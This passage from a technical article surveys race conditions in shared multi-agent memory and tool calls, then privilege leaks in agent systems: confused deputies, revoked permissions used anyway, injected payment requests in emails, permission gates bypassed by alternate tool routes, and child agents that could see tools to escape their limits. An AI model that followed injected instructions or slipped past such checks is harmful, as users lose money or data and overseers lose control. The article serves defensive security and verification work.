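Khan observed such losses on Letta, a server on which several agents can share a block of memory. In each of six rounds, four agents simultaneously had to read a shared plan and append a step to it. Of the 24 new steps, 18 disappeared. On average, one step per round survived, as expected if all four agents started from the same copy of the plan. Letta's documentation warns of this and advises developers to give each agent its own section of the block.

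The order of updates can matter even when no update is lost. In an example from CrewAI's forum, *Are parallel `@listen(start_event)` handlers expected to mutate shared state deterministically?*, one handler doubles a counter and adds 10, while another adds 100. Starting from 0, the counter ends at 110 if the doubling handler runs first and at 210 if it runs second. Both results match some order of running the handlers one at a time, so a method that only prevents lost updates would allow either. A developer who needs one of these results has to specify the order in the workflow.

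### Stale reads and three related anomalies

The fault in the travel example is that the date in the trip record changes while the flight agent is generating its request. No update is lost, because the flight agent only reads the record. To define such faults exactly, Khan models each piece of an agent's work as an operation with three phases. In the read phase, the agent copies the values of some records and the list of available tools. In the generation phase, it produces its planned writes and its tool call. In the write phase, it commits all its writes to shared memory at once. A log collects the committed operations, and the length of the log serves as the clock.

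**Stale generation.** Operation *i* suffers stale generation if an operation *j* by a different agent wrote to a record that *i* had read, *j* wrote a different value from the one *i* had read, and

read time of *i* < write time of *j* < write time of *i*

The flight agent reads 14 June at time 0, the traveller's agent writes 21 June at time 1, and the flight agent commits its booking at time 2. The model checker TLC finds a counterexample with the same pattern, with two agents, one record and five states. The four bad orders in the table of totals also meet the condition, because the second agent to write had read the total before the first agent changed it.

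The condition can also raise a false alarm. If the traveller's agent moves the trip to 21 June and back to 14 June while the flight agent is generating, the booking is right, but the first of the two writes still satisfies the condition.

In a **phantom tool** fault, an agent plans to use a tool that is listed when the agent reads the tool list but gone when the agent commits. In the smallest counterexample, which has four states, the agent sees two tools and plans to use one, somebody removes that tool, and the agent commits anyway. MCP's notification rules permit this. A revoked permission can cause the same fault.

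In a **causal cascade**, an operation survives although it depends, directly or through others, on one that the system has aborted. This can happen with only two operations. For example, the flight agent writes an arrival time to the trip record, and the hotel agent reads it and books a room for that night. The system then aborts the flight agent's operation and withdraws the arrival time, but the room booking stays. Detecting this reliably requires a log of which operation produced each value that an agent read. Without that log, an investigator can only look for values that no surviving write produced, and a value that was in the record from the start would look the same.

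In **tool-effect reordering**, an operation issues two or more writes and the runtime carries them out in a different order. This can happen with only one agent, two records and three states. Khan's condition doesn't test whether the order matters, so it also flags harmless reorderings of unrelated writes.

### Levels L0 to L4

Khan arranges the anomalies in levels, each of which excludes one more than the level below:

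| Level | Newly excluded | Mechanism | Khan's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | None | Live agents |
| L1 | Stale generation | Locks, or a check before each commit | Live agents |
| L2 | Causal cascade | Record which operations each one depends on, and abort the dependants too | Scripted runs, and replays of sessions with real models |
| L3 | Tool-effect reordering | Release effects in the order of issue | Scripted runs, and ToolNode with simulated tools |
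| L4 | Phantom tool | Keep a fixed copy of the tool list, or check it before commit | Scripted runs |

The order of the levels is a choice. Four anomalies can be excluded one at a time in 4! = 24 orders, and the five levels cover only five of the 2⁴ = 16 possible subsets. A system that excludes only phantom tools is on none of the five levels, although it may suit agents whose tool list changes every hour.

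Khan supported the levels with proofs in Verus, which checks proofs about Rust programs. The proofs show that, given a complete log, the detectors report exactly the anomalies they should (or, for cascades, the broader condition about unexplained values), and that each level has a mechanism that prevents the anomalies the level promises to exclude. One of the two mechanisms for L4, a fixed copy of the tool list, guarantees that the agent calls the tool it planned to call, but the call still fails if an outside server has withdrawn the tool. For outside tools, the other mechanism, checking the list again just before the call, is better.

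### Why a snapshot is not enough

Databases often give each transaction a snapshot, a consistent view of the data at one moment. Snapshots do not prevent stale generation. The flight agent effectively had one, since it read 14 June at time 0, when the trip record contained that date. The fault arose between the read and the commit. TLC confirmed this by finding a run in which every read returns the latest value at the time of reading and stale generation still occurs.

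So a system also has to control what happens after the read. Khan proved that an operation is free from stale generation only if either nobody changes what the agent read until it commits, or every change in between writes the value the agent already had. A lock enforces the first condition. A check before commit compares the agent's copy with the current record and rejects the commit if they differ.

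The check has to cover agents that write nothing. In one of Khan's test workloads, a reporter writes a ticket, a triager sets its priority and an engineer resolves it. In three of 100 sessions, the triager read the first version of the ticket and handed over to the engineer without writing anything, and the reporter then wrote a second version. The runtime checked only commits that contained writes, as databases commonly do, so the triager's judgement reached the engineer unchecked.

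### The lost todo list in deer-flow

deer-flow is an agent application from the technology company ByteDance, built on LangGraph. In May 2026, issue 3123 in its tracker described a todo list that was visible while the agent was working and disappeared when the run finished. According to Khan, deer-flow's own regression test traces the loss to a later step that returned an update with the todo list set to "None". LangGraph keeps the last value it receives for any item without a reducer, so "None" replaced the list. deer-flow's state definition had reducers for artifacts and viewed images but not for the todo list.

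Khan reproduced the loss without a language model. Two todos disappeared when the later step ran, and both survived once he added deer-flow's own reducer. The project's fix, number 3180, added that reducer but caused a new error, because a LangChain component for managing todo lists declares the same item with a different type and LangGraph rejects conflicting declarations (issue 3199). Removing the reducer brings back the loss. Having both components use a single definition solves both problems.

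In *Channel "files" already exists with a different type*, a forum user reported the same error for a list of files. It appeared in previously working code after an upgrade of the LangChain packages.

The deer-flow bug is a lost update, but as described it doesn't depend on timing, because the later step always ran after the list existed and would have erased it at any speed. By the test of reordering concurrent steps, the bug is a missing merge rule, not a race. It shows that LangGraph's default can silently discard data, which also matters for races, but it isn't evidence that races occur in deer-flow.

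Khan also proved that a reducer that appends every update never loses one. Appending suits a list of search results better than a todo list, where an agent needs to tick off or delete items. A reducer that ignores empty updates and otherwise keeps the latest list would prevent the deer-flow bug, but it would still lose one agent's change if two agents changed the list at the same time.

Khan searched GitHub for LangGraph's error about conflicting parallel updates and found issues or pull requests that mention it in 34 repositories outside the LangChain organisation. The error doesn't always indicate a harmful conflict. In *Deep Agents*, a forum user got it for `load_id`, an identifier that never changes. The count also leaves out updates lost without an error, so it doesn't measure how common harmful conflicts or silent losses are.

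### Reordered tool calls in LangGraph's ToolNode

ToolNode is the LangGraph component that runs the tool calls a model generates. LangChain's *ToolNode* reference page lists parallel execution among the component's functions. If a model requests several calls in one turn, ToolNode starts them together, and the order in which they take effect depends on how quickly each tool runs.

To test the consequences, Khan gave models five tools for launching a service: create a database, update its structure, load reference data, build a search index and open the service to users. The tools were stand-ins that waited for different lengths of time, and the prompt didn't ask for parallel calls. GPT-4o mini requested several calls at once in all 30 turns. The effects happened out of order in 22 of them, including all 18 in which it requested all five steps. Llama 3.2 requested several calls at once in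 3 of 30 turns, and the effects happened out of order in two. Claude Haiku 4.5 always made one call per turn, so its effects stayed in order.

Faster tools always took effect first, and when all the tools took equally long, their effects stayed in the order of the requests. In some runs, the simulated service opened to users before its database existed. This error was not visible in the conversation, because ToolNode returned results in the order of the requests in all 33 turns with several calls. An investigator therefore needs a log of when each tool ran.

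A developer can't rely on every model to request only independent calls in the same turn, and the three models behaved differently on the same task. A model that requests dependent calls together is arguably at fault, since requesting several calls in one turn may imply that they don't depend on each other.

Khan cites LangGraph's issue 6624 as documentation of the parallel execution, but the issue is about a different fault. In *ToolNode doesn't collect all interrupts from parallel tool execution*, jamesheavey describes three drawing tools that each pause to ask a person a question. LangGraph recorded only the question about a square, and the tool for drawing a circle received the answer. Khan identifies the Python function `asyncio.gather` as the cause of the reordering, but it appears in the issue only as part of jamesheavey's hypothesis, and the issue was still labeled as awaiting confirmation.

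The printed log does support Khan's point, though, because the square tool printed its message before the circle tool did, even though the simulated model requested the circle first. The fault jamesheavey reports may also be the more dangerous one. If the questions were requests for approval, a traveller's "yes" to the hotel could release the payment for the flight.

Running the calls one at a time removed all the reorderings in Khan's test, but it makes the turn slower, since five one-second calls take five seconds instead of one. He also proved that a less restrictive rule works: the tools run in parallel, but the runtime releases each effect only after all earlier ones are ready. The runtime must be able to hold an effect back for this to work, so a payment tool that charges the card as soon as it runs must still run in order.

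According to Khan, ToolNode has no simple setting for running tool calls sequentially. In *How to specify sequential tool execution*, a forum user received code that queues the calls and passes them on one at a time, but running it led to errors about LangGraph's recursion limit. The user in *Race Condition with Parallel Tool Calls* considered turning off parallel calls but was reluctant to lose the speed. Another framework, Strands Agents, does have a setting for this. The default is "concurrent", and the alternative, "sequential", runs a turn's tool calls one at a time.

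### Five remedies for the wrong booking

The remedies for races on shared state differ in when they act. Here is what each would do in the travel example:

| Remedy | What happens to the booking for 14 June | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Locking | The traveller's agent can't change the date until the flight agent has booked | Other agents wait or lose their turn |
| Validation before commit | The flight agent's commit fails, and it generates a new request for 21 June | One repeated generation per conflict |
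| Compensation | The system cancels the flight once something detects the mismatch | Fees, and other agents may already have relied on the booking |
| Progress-gated tool calls | The runtime holds the call back or retries it if the date has changed | An adapter for every tool |
| Mergeable data types | The booking goes ahead | Agents can still contradict each other |

Locking prevents the race, but if the flight agent books 14 June and the date then changes, somebody still has to rebook. With the lock, the booking already exists when the traveller's agent changes the date, so that agent can find it and act on it.

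### The measured cost of locking and validation

Khan compared unprotected agents with locking and validation on three workloads. In edit-review, an editor and a reviewer both read a document before either writes. In plan-execute, an executor reads a plan only after a planner has written it. The third is the triage workload with the ticket. The table gives the share of sessions with stale generation, out of 100 sessions per cell with GPT-4o:

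| Runtime | Edit-review | Plan-execute | Triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 100% | 0% | 33% |
| Locking | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Validation of commits with writes | 0% | 0% | 3% |

On the triage workload, sessions with locking cost 1.6 times as much as unprotected sessions with GPT-4o and about 2.2 times as much with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The dollar amounts were small, about half a cent per session instead of a third of a cent with GPT-4o. On the other two workloads, locking added little or nothing to the cost.

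Token use with validation was indistinguishable from that of unprotected agents in the same sessions. In a separate test that compared matching sessions, with 30 sessions per cell, agents with validation used about 8% more tokens on plan-execute. Agents have no real conflicts in that workload, so the test created conflicts by rejecting each commit with a probability of 5%. The 8% increase therefore reflects the chosen conflict rate, not a fixed overhead of validation.

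A better guide is a third experiment, in which Khan varied how often agents collided. Over 155 paired sessions with GPT-4o mini, the extra tokens followed a straight line:

overhead ≈ 108% × share of commits rejected

Each rejection thus adds about one repeated generation. If the check rejects one commit in ten, an agent system uses about 11% more tokens, and if it rejects half, about 54% more. A developer can measure the rejection rate in a trial run and use it to estimate the extra token use.

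In edit-review, both locking and validation discarded the reviewer's write in every session, so the document never received the review. The zeros for edit-review, which suggest that protection added no overhead, are partly due to nobody redoing the lost work. In an earlier test with scripted agents, locking dropped 41% of all operations and validation rejected 21%. A comparison of remedies should also count completed work, just as a solution to the dining philosophers problem must let the philosophers eat as well as avoid deadlock.

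### Compensation, progress and merging

*SagaLLM* (2025) uses compensation for plans that several agents carry out. It adapts the saga, an older database technique that divides a long job into steps and pairs each step with an action that compensates for it. If the hotel booking fails after the flight agent has booked, the system cancels the flight. SagaLLM also validates the agents' outputs and manages the context they work from. In Khan's informal comparison, it excludes causal cascades if every step has a compensating action, but it does not exclude stale generation. In the case of the wrong booking, the flight agent's step succeeds, so no failure triggers the compensation, and only a separate check would reveal the mismatch.

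*Atomix* (2026) controls when a tool call takes effect. It fixes which resources each call touches and tracks progress on each resource separately. If something a call has read is out of date, Atomix aborts and retries the call. It then finalises the effect by a rule for that type of effect. Each tool needs an adapter of about 17 lines of code. In the paper's experiments, Atomix was in the top group for clean runs and neither made calls wait nor rejected any. Khan places Atomix's strongest configuration at L3. The system doesn't yet run across several machines.

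Conflict-free replicated data types (CRDTs) let agents change their own copies of shared data freely, and the copies end up identical whatever order the changes arrive in. A CRDT can prevent the lost update in the spending total by storing "add €300" and "add €200" as separate entries, so the total is always €500. This doesn't work for a travel date, because 14 June and 21 June can't be combined. Keeping the later change makes all copies agree, but it doesn't notify the flight agent that its copy is out of date.

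*CodeCRDT* (2025) tested the approach in 600 trials in which several agents wrote code at once. Agents claimed tasks before starting, and the protocol guaranteed that no two worked on the same one. The copies of the text always converged, yet the agents still produced code that conflicted in meaning. For example, one agent can rename a function while another writes a call to the old name. Measured per character, parallel work was 11% to 52% faster on five of six tasks. But parallel agents tended to write more code, so a job could still take longer. Khan places CodeCRDT at L0 because merging doesn't prevent stale generation, but adds that this doesn't judge its quality, since CodeCRDT has a different aim.

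### Effects that nobody can undo

Rejecting a commit protects shared memory but does not undo actions the agent has already taken elsewhere. If the flight agent emails the traveller a confirmation before its commit fails, the system can discard the agent's planned writes but cannot unsend the email. It can only send a correction, and the traveller may already have booked a taxi. Refunding a payment likewise requires a new transaction, which may take days or incur a fee.

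Database recovery assumes that a system can reverse whatever an aborted transaction did. If the system can't, it must prevent the fault. An agent should therefore do its reversible work first, validate what it has read, and only then take irreversible actions such as making a payment or sending a message. Validating just before the action shortens the period in which a race can cause a fault from the whole generation phase to the time between validation and the action.

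A small gap remains because the check and the payment happen in different systems. To close it, the payment service would have to check the trip record itself and block changes to it until the payment is complete.

Cascades need the same caution. If the hotel agent pays for a non-refundable room based on a flight that the system may still withdraw, cancelling that flight would leave a payment that nobody can reverse. The hotel agent should wait until the flight is final before it pays, even if that makes the trip slower to book.

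### How common these races are

Khan built the workloads in his main experiments to produce or avoid races, so the rates don't show how often races occur in practice. In edit-review, both agents have to read the document before either writes, which guarantees the anomaly. He describes the experiments as a test of whether the detector can tell different workloads apart.

He also ran two studies on material that he had not designed around the anomaly. In the first, he modelled six scenarios on public examples for LangGraph and AutoGen and ran each 100 times with GPT-4o. Stale generation occurred in 90 of the 100 sessions with a shared workspace and in none of the 500 without one. In the second, he applied the detector to 600 recorded runs from the MAST dataset and found no cases. Few of those runs contained agents that read and later wrote shared data, and he could not convert the other 642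 runs in the public file into the format the detector needs. Both results suggest that a system's design largely determines whether it can have this fault.

Designers can check for possible races before running any agents. Khan examined 16 common arrangements of agents to see whether one agent could read an item that another might write during the same parallel step. This was possible in six arrangements, including swarms and shared blackboards. The other ten prevented it by separating the data, merging updates or running the agents in sequence. When he ran the agents in parallel with three different models, stale generation appeared in all 20 trials of each susceptible arrangement and in no trial of the others.

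Khan found no framework in use that keeps an old copy of its own shared state through a long generation phase. LangGraph and Letta both supply fresh state before each step. But the memory block in Letta can still change during a step, and the 18 lost additions could only have happened because something wrote back an old copy. The results of earlier tool calls also stay in an agent's context, and frameworks don't refresh them. In the cluster run that Lyu and colleagues recorded, the repair agent acted on a list of services that was already out of date.

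The evidence for the higher levels is weaker. To test L2 with real models, Khan had a planner write a plan, an executor act on it and a supervisor decide whether to withdraw it. The supervisors withdrew 120 plans in 600 sessions, at rates ranging from zero with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 44.5% with Llama 3.2. He then replayed each session with and without dependency tracking. The executor's result outlived the withdrawn plan in all 120 cases without tracking and in none with it. The rules of the two runtimes guarantee this outcome, so the test shows that the program works but not that cascades are common. It does give an idea of how often tracking discards the executor's work, which happened in a fifth of all sessions.

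L3 and L4 have not been tested with live agents and real tools. Khan, the only author, wrote the definitions, detectors, runtimes and workloads. The checked proofs reduce the risk of a reasoning error, but they can't show that the definitions capture the faults that matter. The best evidence for that would be tests by other people on systems in use.

### What the deterministic-output assumption affects

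Khan assumes that the same inputs always produce the same output. The assumption matters only when concluding that an agent that used an old value would have acted differently with the new one. The detectors examine what agents actually read and wrote, and the proofs about prevention allow an agent to write any value, so both also apply to models that sample their output at random.

To find out how often that step is justified, Khan gave agents the new value in place of the old one and compared their decisions:

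| Decision | Cases | Decision changed |
|---|---|---|
| Priority of a ticket, in a constructed test | 200 | 75% |
| Reviewer's assessment of a document | 43 | 100% |
| Engineer's resolution of a ticket | 33 | 55% |
| Editor's text for a document | 100 | 0% |

The last three rows come from the sessions with live agents. In those sessions, the old value was always an empty record that the agent had read before anybody filled it in, so these cases differ from a date that changes. A language model classified the engineer's and the editor's decisions as changed or unchanged, and its labels matched a human coder's in 59 of 60 cases.

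An alarm thus matters much more for some agents than for others. The editor wrote its text without using what it had read, whereas the reviewer's whole task depended on what it had read. Of the 143 alarms in edit-review, only the reviewer's 43 made a difference. Khan suggests that a runtime could use an agent's role to estimate how likely an old value is to change its decision, and reject a commit only if that likelihood exceeds a threshold. The estimate would be high for the flight agent, because it copies the date straight into the booking.

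## Checking for privilege leaks

A system can keep its data consistent, finish every task and still let an agent do or learn something that its user had no right to. Suppose two travellers, Ana and Ben, use the same travel system, and its payment server holds a key that can cancel any booking. Three different faults are possible:

| Fault | Example | Property that rules it out | Runs needed to show a violation |
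|---|---|---|---|
| Confused deputy | Ana's agent asks the payment server to cancel Ben's booking, and the server does so with its own key | The person behind a request has the right to every action it causes | One |
| Check-then-use | The server checks that Ana may use the company card, her manager withdraws the permission, and the server charges the card | The permission still holds when the action happens | One |
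| Leak through permitted calls | One agent reads Ana's diary and writes to the trip record, and the hotel agent learns from the record that she is having an operation | What the hotel agent sees doesn't depend on the private part of the diary | Two |

### Recording who asked

Norm Hardy described the confused deputy in 1988. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells his example, in which a compiler had the right to write usage statistics to a system directory. A user specified a billing file in that directory as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it. The paper defines the problem by four conditions: the user lacks a privilege, the deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy uses the privilege as a result.

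In a TLA+ model, an invariant can rule this out:

```
Authorised ==
  \A e \in effects :
     <<e.asker, e.action, e.object>> \in e.rights
```

Here `effects` contains every action so far, and `e.rights` contains the permissions in force when the action happened. The invariant is an ordinary safety property, so TLC can check it. But `e.asker` must be the person at the start of the chain. If the model records only the last caller, which may be a server with wide permissions, the invariant holds and TLC doesn't report the fault.

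Checking permissions against the right user may not be enough. In an example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a user asks an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text requesting a payment. The orchestrator passes this request to a finance agent without mentioning that the task was read-only, and the payment tool receives a valid credential and pays. If the user is entitled to make payments, `Authorised` still holds. `rights` should therefore contain only what the user granted for this task, which may be much less than everything the user may do. *Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) similarly ties authority to the request. A deputy can't add its own permissions to somebody else's request, although it can start a separate chain of actions on its own authority.

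*MCP-38* (2026), a classification of threats to MCP systems, describes how a server that connects agents to an outside service can become a confused deputy. The server uses one identity with that service for all its clients. When a user consents to access for one client, the service records the consent under the shared identity, so another client may get access the user never approved. The server should ask for consent separately for each client.

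CVE-2026-25536, a fault in MCP's TypeScript SDK that sent results to the wrong client, is a documented case of a server misusing its authority. The server was allowed to handle both clients' data, but each client was entitled only to its own. Neither client had requested the other's data, so this was not a confused deputy. To catch this fault, a model needs another invariant: each result goes only to the client whose request produced it.

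### What the confinement theorem proves

Schlapbach calls a process capability-confined if no reachable state involves unauthorised access to a channel. He proves this for a tool of the following form:

```
Tool = (ν key) name?(params).execute⟨params, key⟩.result!⟨output⟩.0
```

The restriction keeps `key` inside the tool, and a type system forbids sending it out. This is intended for API keys or database passwords that must stay inside a server.

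The theorem covers who can hold the key, but not who can benefit from it. The tool accepts `params` from any process that can send on `name`, without checking who sent them. If Ana's agent sends Ben's booking number, the tool uses the key to cancel his booking. The theorem still holds because the key has stayed inside the server, but the server is a confused deputy.

Preventing leaks also depends more on the types than on the restriction, because π-calculus processes can send each other restricted names. Schlapbach says the types prevent this but doesn't give the typing rules. A real key is a string, and a server might include it in an error message, so the rules would also have to cover `output`.

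Adding the caller's name to `params` would not fix the confused deputy, because Ana's agent could write "Ben". A better repair gives each traveller's client a separate channel. Leaving out refusals, the server becomes:

```
Server = (ν key)
  ( !ana?(b, k). if owner(b) = Ana then cancel⟨b, key⟩.k!⟨done⟩.0
  | !ben?(b, k). if owner(b) = Ben then cancel⟨b, key⟩.k!⟨done⟩.0 )
```

If only Ana's client has the channel `ana`, a request on that channel must come from her client. The server now controls what each caller can do with the key. In real systems, credentials replace the channels. In *SMCP*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose that every MCP call carry verified identity and delegation details, though they support the design with examples rather than measurements. But *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) points out that a compromised signer can sign a false claim that satisfies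 the policy.

### Delegation that can only narrow authority

When the lead agent gives the flight agent a subtask, it also hands over some authority. Several designs from 2026 require attenuation, which means a delegated grant can never contain more authority than the grant it comes from.

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) defines a grant by its holder, its purpose, the kinds of data it covers, the permitted operations, the permitted destinations, how many more times the holder may delegate, and whether somebody has revoked it. A new grant must fall within the old one on every point. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves by induction that no chain of such steps permits an effect outside the original grant, because each grant lies within the one before it. The paper also cites an A2A implementation whose developers checked 5,400 generated chains at about 0.22 milliseconds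 per step.

Attenuation limits what each agent can do, but not what several agents can do together. With a budget of €500, the lead agent can grant €400 each to the flight agent and the hotel agent. Each grant is smaller than the original budget, but together the two agents can spend €800. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) therefore requires that the budgets of concurrent grants total no more than the remaining budget, and that the system update the remainder atomically, in one uninterruptible step. Without an atomic update, simultaneous delegations could cause a lost update, as with the trip's spending total.

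Tran-Truong and colleagues tested DelegateGuard on five office workflows, such as summarising a contract. It blocked all 45 attacks and allowed all 45 harmless counterparts. They describe this as a check that the program follows its rules, because each attack asked for something that the grant plainly excluded. Two small language models proposed the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of the 45 cases, so refusal by these models would have given little protection. The researchers then ran complete workflows with scripted agents:

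| Protection | Attacked runs that leaked data | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 100% |
| List of permitted destinations | 20% | 100% |
| Labels on data | 20% | 100% |
| Filter for secret text | 0% | 20% |
| DelegateGuard | 20% | 100% |

The remaining leaks under DelegateGuard all occurred in code review, where the agent's job is to post a comment that outsiders can read. The researchers prove that no monitor can prevent such leaks if it ignores the content and amount of what an agent sends, because it cannot distinguish a harmless comment from one containing a secret.

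A simple list of permitted destinations does as well as DelegateGuard in the table. In ten other cases, five with a revoked grant and five with the wrong data going to a permitted destination, DelegateGuard blocked all ten and the list blocked none. However, DelegateGuard depends heavily on the first grant. When the researchers added one unnecessary outside destination to that grant, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded.

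*A Formal Security Framework for Model Context Protocol-Based Tool Access* (Alam, 2026) states delegation and least privilege as axioms for MCP systems. In simulations, the framework reduced successful attacks by 91.3% and added 4.7% to the average delay. The attacks that still succeeded presumably exploited something the axioms don't cover or a place where the program doesn't follow them, so both are worth checking next.

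### Permissions that change before the action

In the check-then-use example, the server takes two steps and the manager takes one, so there are 3!/(2! × 1!) = 3 interleavings:

| Order | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Withdraw, check, charge | The check fails and the server doesn't charge the card |
| Check, withdraw, charge | The server charges the card without permission |
| Check, charge, withdraw | The charge was permitted |

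The invariant `Authorised` fails in the middle order because `e.rights` records the rights held at the moment of the charge. If a modeller records the rights at the moment of the check instead, the invariant holds in all three orders and the fault goes undetected. The phantom-tool anomaly is similar, with a tool disappearing instead of a permission.

Tran-Truong and colleagues rightly require DelegateGuard to ensure that every grant in the chain is active when the action takes place, but their proof establishes only that the grants were active when the monitor approved the action. This is enough if approval and action form one step, or if the monitor delays revocations in between. Their revocation tests cancel the task before the worker makes its request, so they don't cover revocation between approval and action. *AGENTCAP* (2026) verifies every grant in a chain again instead of relying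 on an earlier result. This removes the danger of an old approval, but a grant could still be revoked between the new check and the action.

A worker that has lost its connection may never learn of a revocation. AOS therefore gives each delegation an expiry time and a maximum delay for revocations to take effect. The property then becomes, for example, "no agent acts more than 30 seconds after a revocation", which is also a safety property. For high-risk actions, AOS recommends short-lived grants and a live check.

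### Permission routes and child agents in Metis

*Metis* (Yu, 2026) presents a runtime for coding agents that sends tool calls through a single permission gate. If a model requests several calls at once, the runtime settles all pending permission questions before starting any of the calls, so a user can't refuse one call after others have started. But the last call may run some time after it was approved. If its permission is withdrawn in the meantime, the call will still run unless the runtime checks again.

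A companion program lets agents control desktop applications. Before it sends a click or keystroke, it checks which application is in front, and it reuses the result for up to 250 milliseconds. If another window comes to the front within that time, the agent may type into an application it has no permission to control.

Agents can often cause the same effect in several ways. For example, they can change a file with a built-in tool, a shell command, an alias for another tool, an MCP tool or an MCP tool loaded by a plugin. If a gate covers only four of these routes, an agent can bypass it through the fifth. Yu tested one permitted and one forbidden change on each route, and all ten of the gate's decisions were correct. Yu tested only the decisions and didn't run the calls, so the test doesn't prove that every real call reaches the gate. In a formal model, it is safest to state the property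 for every step that changes the file, whichever tool causes it.

When an agent starts a child agent in Metis, the child gets a copy of the gate and a filtered list of tools. A tool stays on the list only if the parent has it and neither the child's profile nor the request excludes it. In Yu's experiment, a child with both protections could not carry out an unauthorised action, and it saw none of five tools that could have helped it escape its limits. Without them, the action succeeded and all five tools were visible. Yu ran one case per condition. Because Yu removed both protections together, the experiment can't separate their effects. It also doesn't cover permissions that change while the child is running, so systems that give child agents a copied gate need a test of whether a revocation in the parent reaches them.

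### Comparing two runs

Suppose a calendar agent may read Ana's diary and write to the trip record, while the hotel agent may read only the trip record. If the calendar agent copies "operation on 20 June" into the record, a monitor can trace the copied text. But the calendar agent could instead request a ground-floor room whenever the diary mentions an operation, and any room otherwise. It copies no private text, yet anyone who knows this rule can infer the operation from the record.

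Non-interference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in 1982, rules out both leaks. It requires that changes in private data not affect what an unauthorised party can observe. In its strict form, it would also stop the calendar agent from choosing travel dates, because they depend on when Ana is free. A practical policy therefore has to state which private information the agent may reveal.

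Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, define such a policy for any two runs *t* and *t′*:

if low(*t*) = low(*t′*) and *D*(hi(*t*)) = *D*(hi(*t′*)), then *α*(obs(*t*)) = *α*(obs(*t′*))

Here low is the public input and hi is the private input. *D* picks out what the agent may reveal, such as Ana's free dates. The term obs stands for what the outsider observes, and *α* keeps only the details that matter to the policy. Two runs with the same public input and the same free dates must therefore look the same to the hotel agent.

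No single run can violate this rule, because every run matches itself. A record that says "ground floor" is harmless if the agent would have written it even without the private data. Pandey and colleagues conclude that a monitor can't detect any violation of this kind if it sees only one run at a time and never raises a false alarm. The developer can accept false alarms, compare runs, or keep the private data away from the agent. In the example, a tool that returns only Ana's free dates would solve the problem, unless the trip needs a ground-floor room.

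To compare runs with an ordinary model checker, we use self-composition:

1. Make two copies of the model, each with its own variables.
2. Start both copies with the same public data and the same free dates, but let the rest of the diary differ.
3. Run both copies, and record what the hotel agent sees in each.
4. Check that its first observation is the same in both copies, then its second, and so on.

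A leak is now a reachable bad state of the doubled system, so TLC can check for it with an invariant. The counterexample contains a run of each copy. The search is larger, since a model with 125 states can have up to 125² = 15,625 pairs of states.

For agents, the modeller also has to decide how the two copies make choices. If each copy can interleave its steps differently, the trip records may differ for reasons unrelated to the diary, and the checker raises a false alarm. Making both copies follow the same order removes these false alarms but hides timing leaks, such as an agent taking longer to answer when there is an operation in the diary.

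The language model's output causes a similar problem. If it can differ freely between the two copies, almost every system fails the check. One solution is to require the same output in both copies until the agent's context differs between them. This treats the model as deterministic, so it ignores random variation. *PACE* (2026) warns that self-composition needs an adequate model of both runs, and that a tool's code doesn't show which inputs an agent will choose.

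Pandey and colleagues applied self-composition with a constraint solver. In their example, a scheduling assistant is allowed to reveal when a user is free but not why the user is busy. The solver found two runs in which the assistant offers slot 10 if a busy period is an ordinary meeting and slot 11 if it is a confidential interview. Nine language models then judged the steps of these runs one at a time, in 30 trials each. Eight approved every step, and Kimi K2.6 blocked a step in three trials. When the researchers showed the models both runs together, eight detected the leak in all 30 trials, and Llama 4 Maverick detected it in 17.

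Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no such leak in 80 trials, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.7%. An early analysis had reported a leak because the analysis program counted a word that happened to differ between the two conditions, although the assistant had offered the same slots in both. *α* therefore has to be chosen with care. Because real models sample their output at random, comparing a finite number of runs gives only statistical evidence of a leak or its absence.

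Some leaks through permitted calls show up in a single run. In 22 of 60 runs in another test, Qwen3-30B revealed more of a calendar in total than the user had agreed to, although each disclosure was permitted by itself. With a guard that compared each action with the user's purpose, this still happened in 20 runs. A guard that kept a running total of what had been disclosed prevented it in every run and blocked none of the harmless runs.

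### Labels and their cost in completed tasks

Most working systems use information-flow control, which attaches labels to data and follows them through the agent, instead of comparing runs. If a language model reads one private document and nine public ones, its output gets the private label, even if the private document had no influence on it. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes more exact tracking through a language model as an open challenge.

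*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system that labels data with who may read it and whether it comes from a trusted source. One policy permits consequential actions only if untrusted data did not influence them. Another lets a tool send data only to people who may read it.

Under these policies, an agent that has read one untrusted email could do very little. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results in variables and shows the main model only the variables' names. A second model without tools can read the contents and answer a narrow question, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. A yes-or-no answer leaves an attacker little room to insert instructions.

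FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which is weaker than non-interference. It stops an agent from sending private text to the wrong reader, but an observer may still learn something from the agent's choice of tools. Costa and colleagues accept this because full non-interference would, in effect, forbid all public output after an agent reads private data.

The researchers tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attacks hidden in the data that agents read. An unprotected agent carried out the attacker's goal 152 times, and FIDES never did. However, FIDES completed fewer tasks. With no attacks, the unprotected agent completed an average of 84% of tasks across the benchmark's four environments, FIDES completed 50%, and a simple agent with the same policies but no variables completed 42%. With OpenAI's o1 model, FIDES's lead over the simple agent grew from 8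 to 16 percentage points. The researchers labelled a field as untrusted if one of the benchmark's attacks used it, but in practice somebody has to choose the labels without knowing the attacks.

Shell commands are harder to control, since a short command can start programs that read many files and contact many servers. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) observes what each command actually reads and combines the labels. It holds file changes in a temporary layer until the command has finished and passed the policy check. It can't take back a network request, so it checks each one before sending it.

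Flowsh could have a check-then-use fault of its own, because its record of a file read may still be in a buffer when the same command tries to send data out. To prevent this, Flowsh pauses the command and processes the buffered records before deciding whether to allow the request.

The researchers used GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office tasks, with three runs each, and on 19 attacks. They assumed that once an attack reached the model, the attacker controlled everything the model generated, so the results don't depend on the model resisting:

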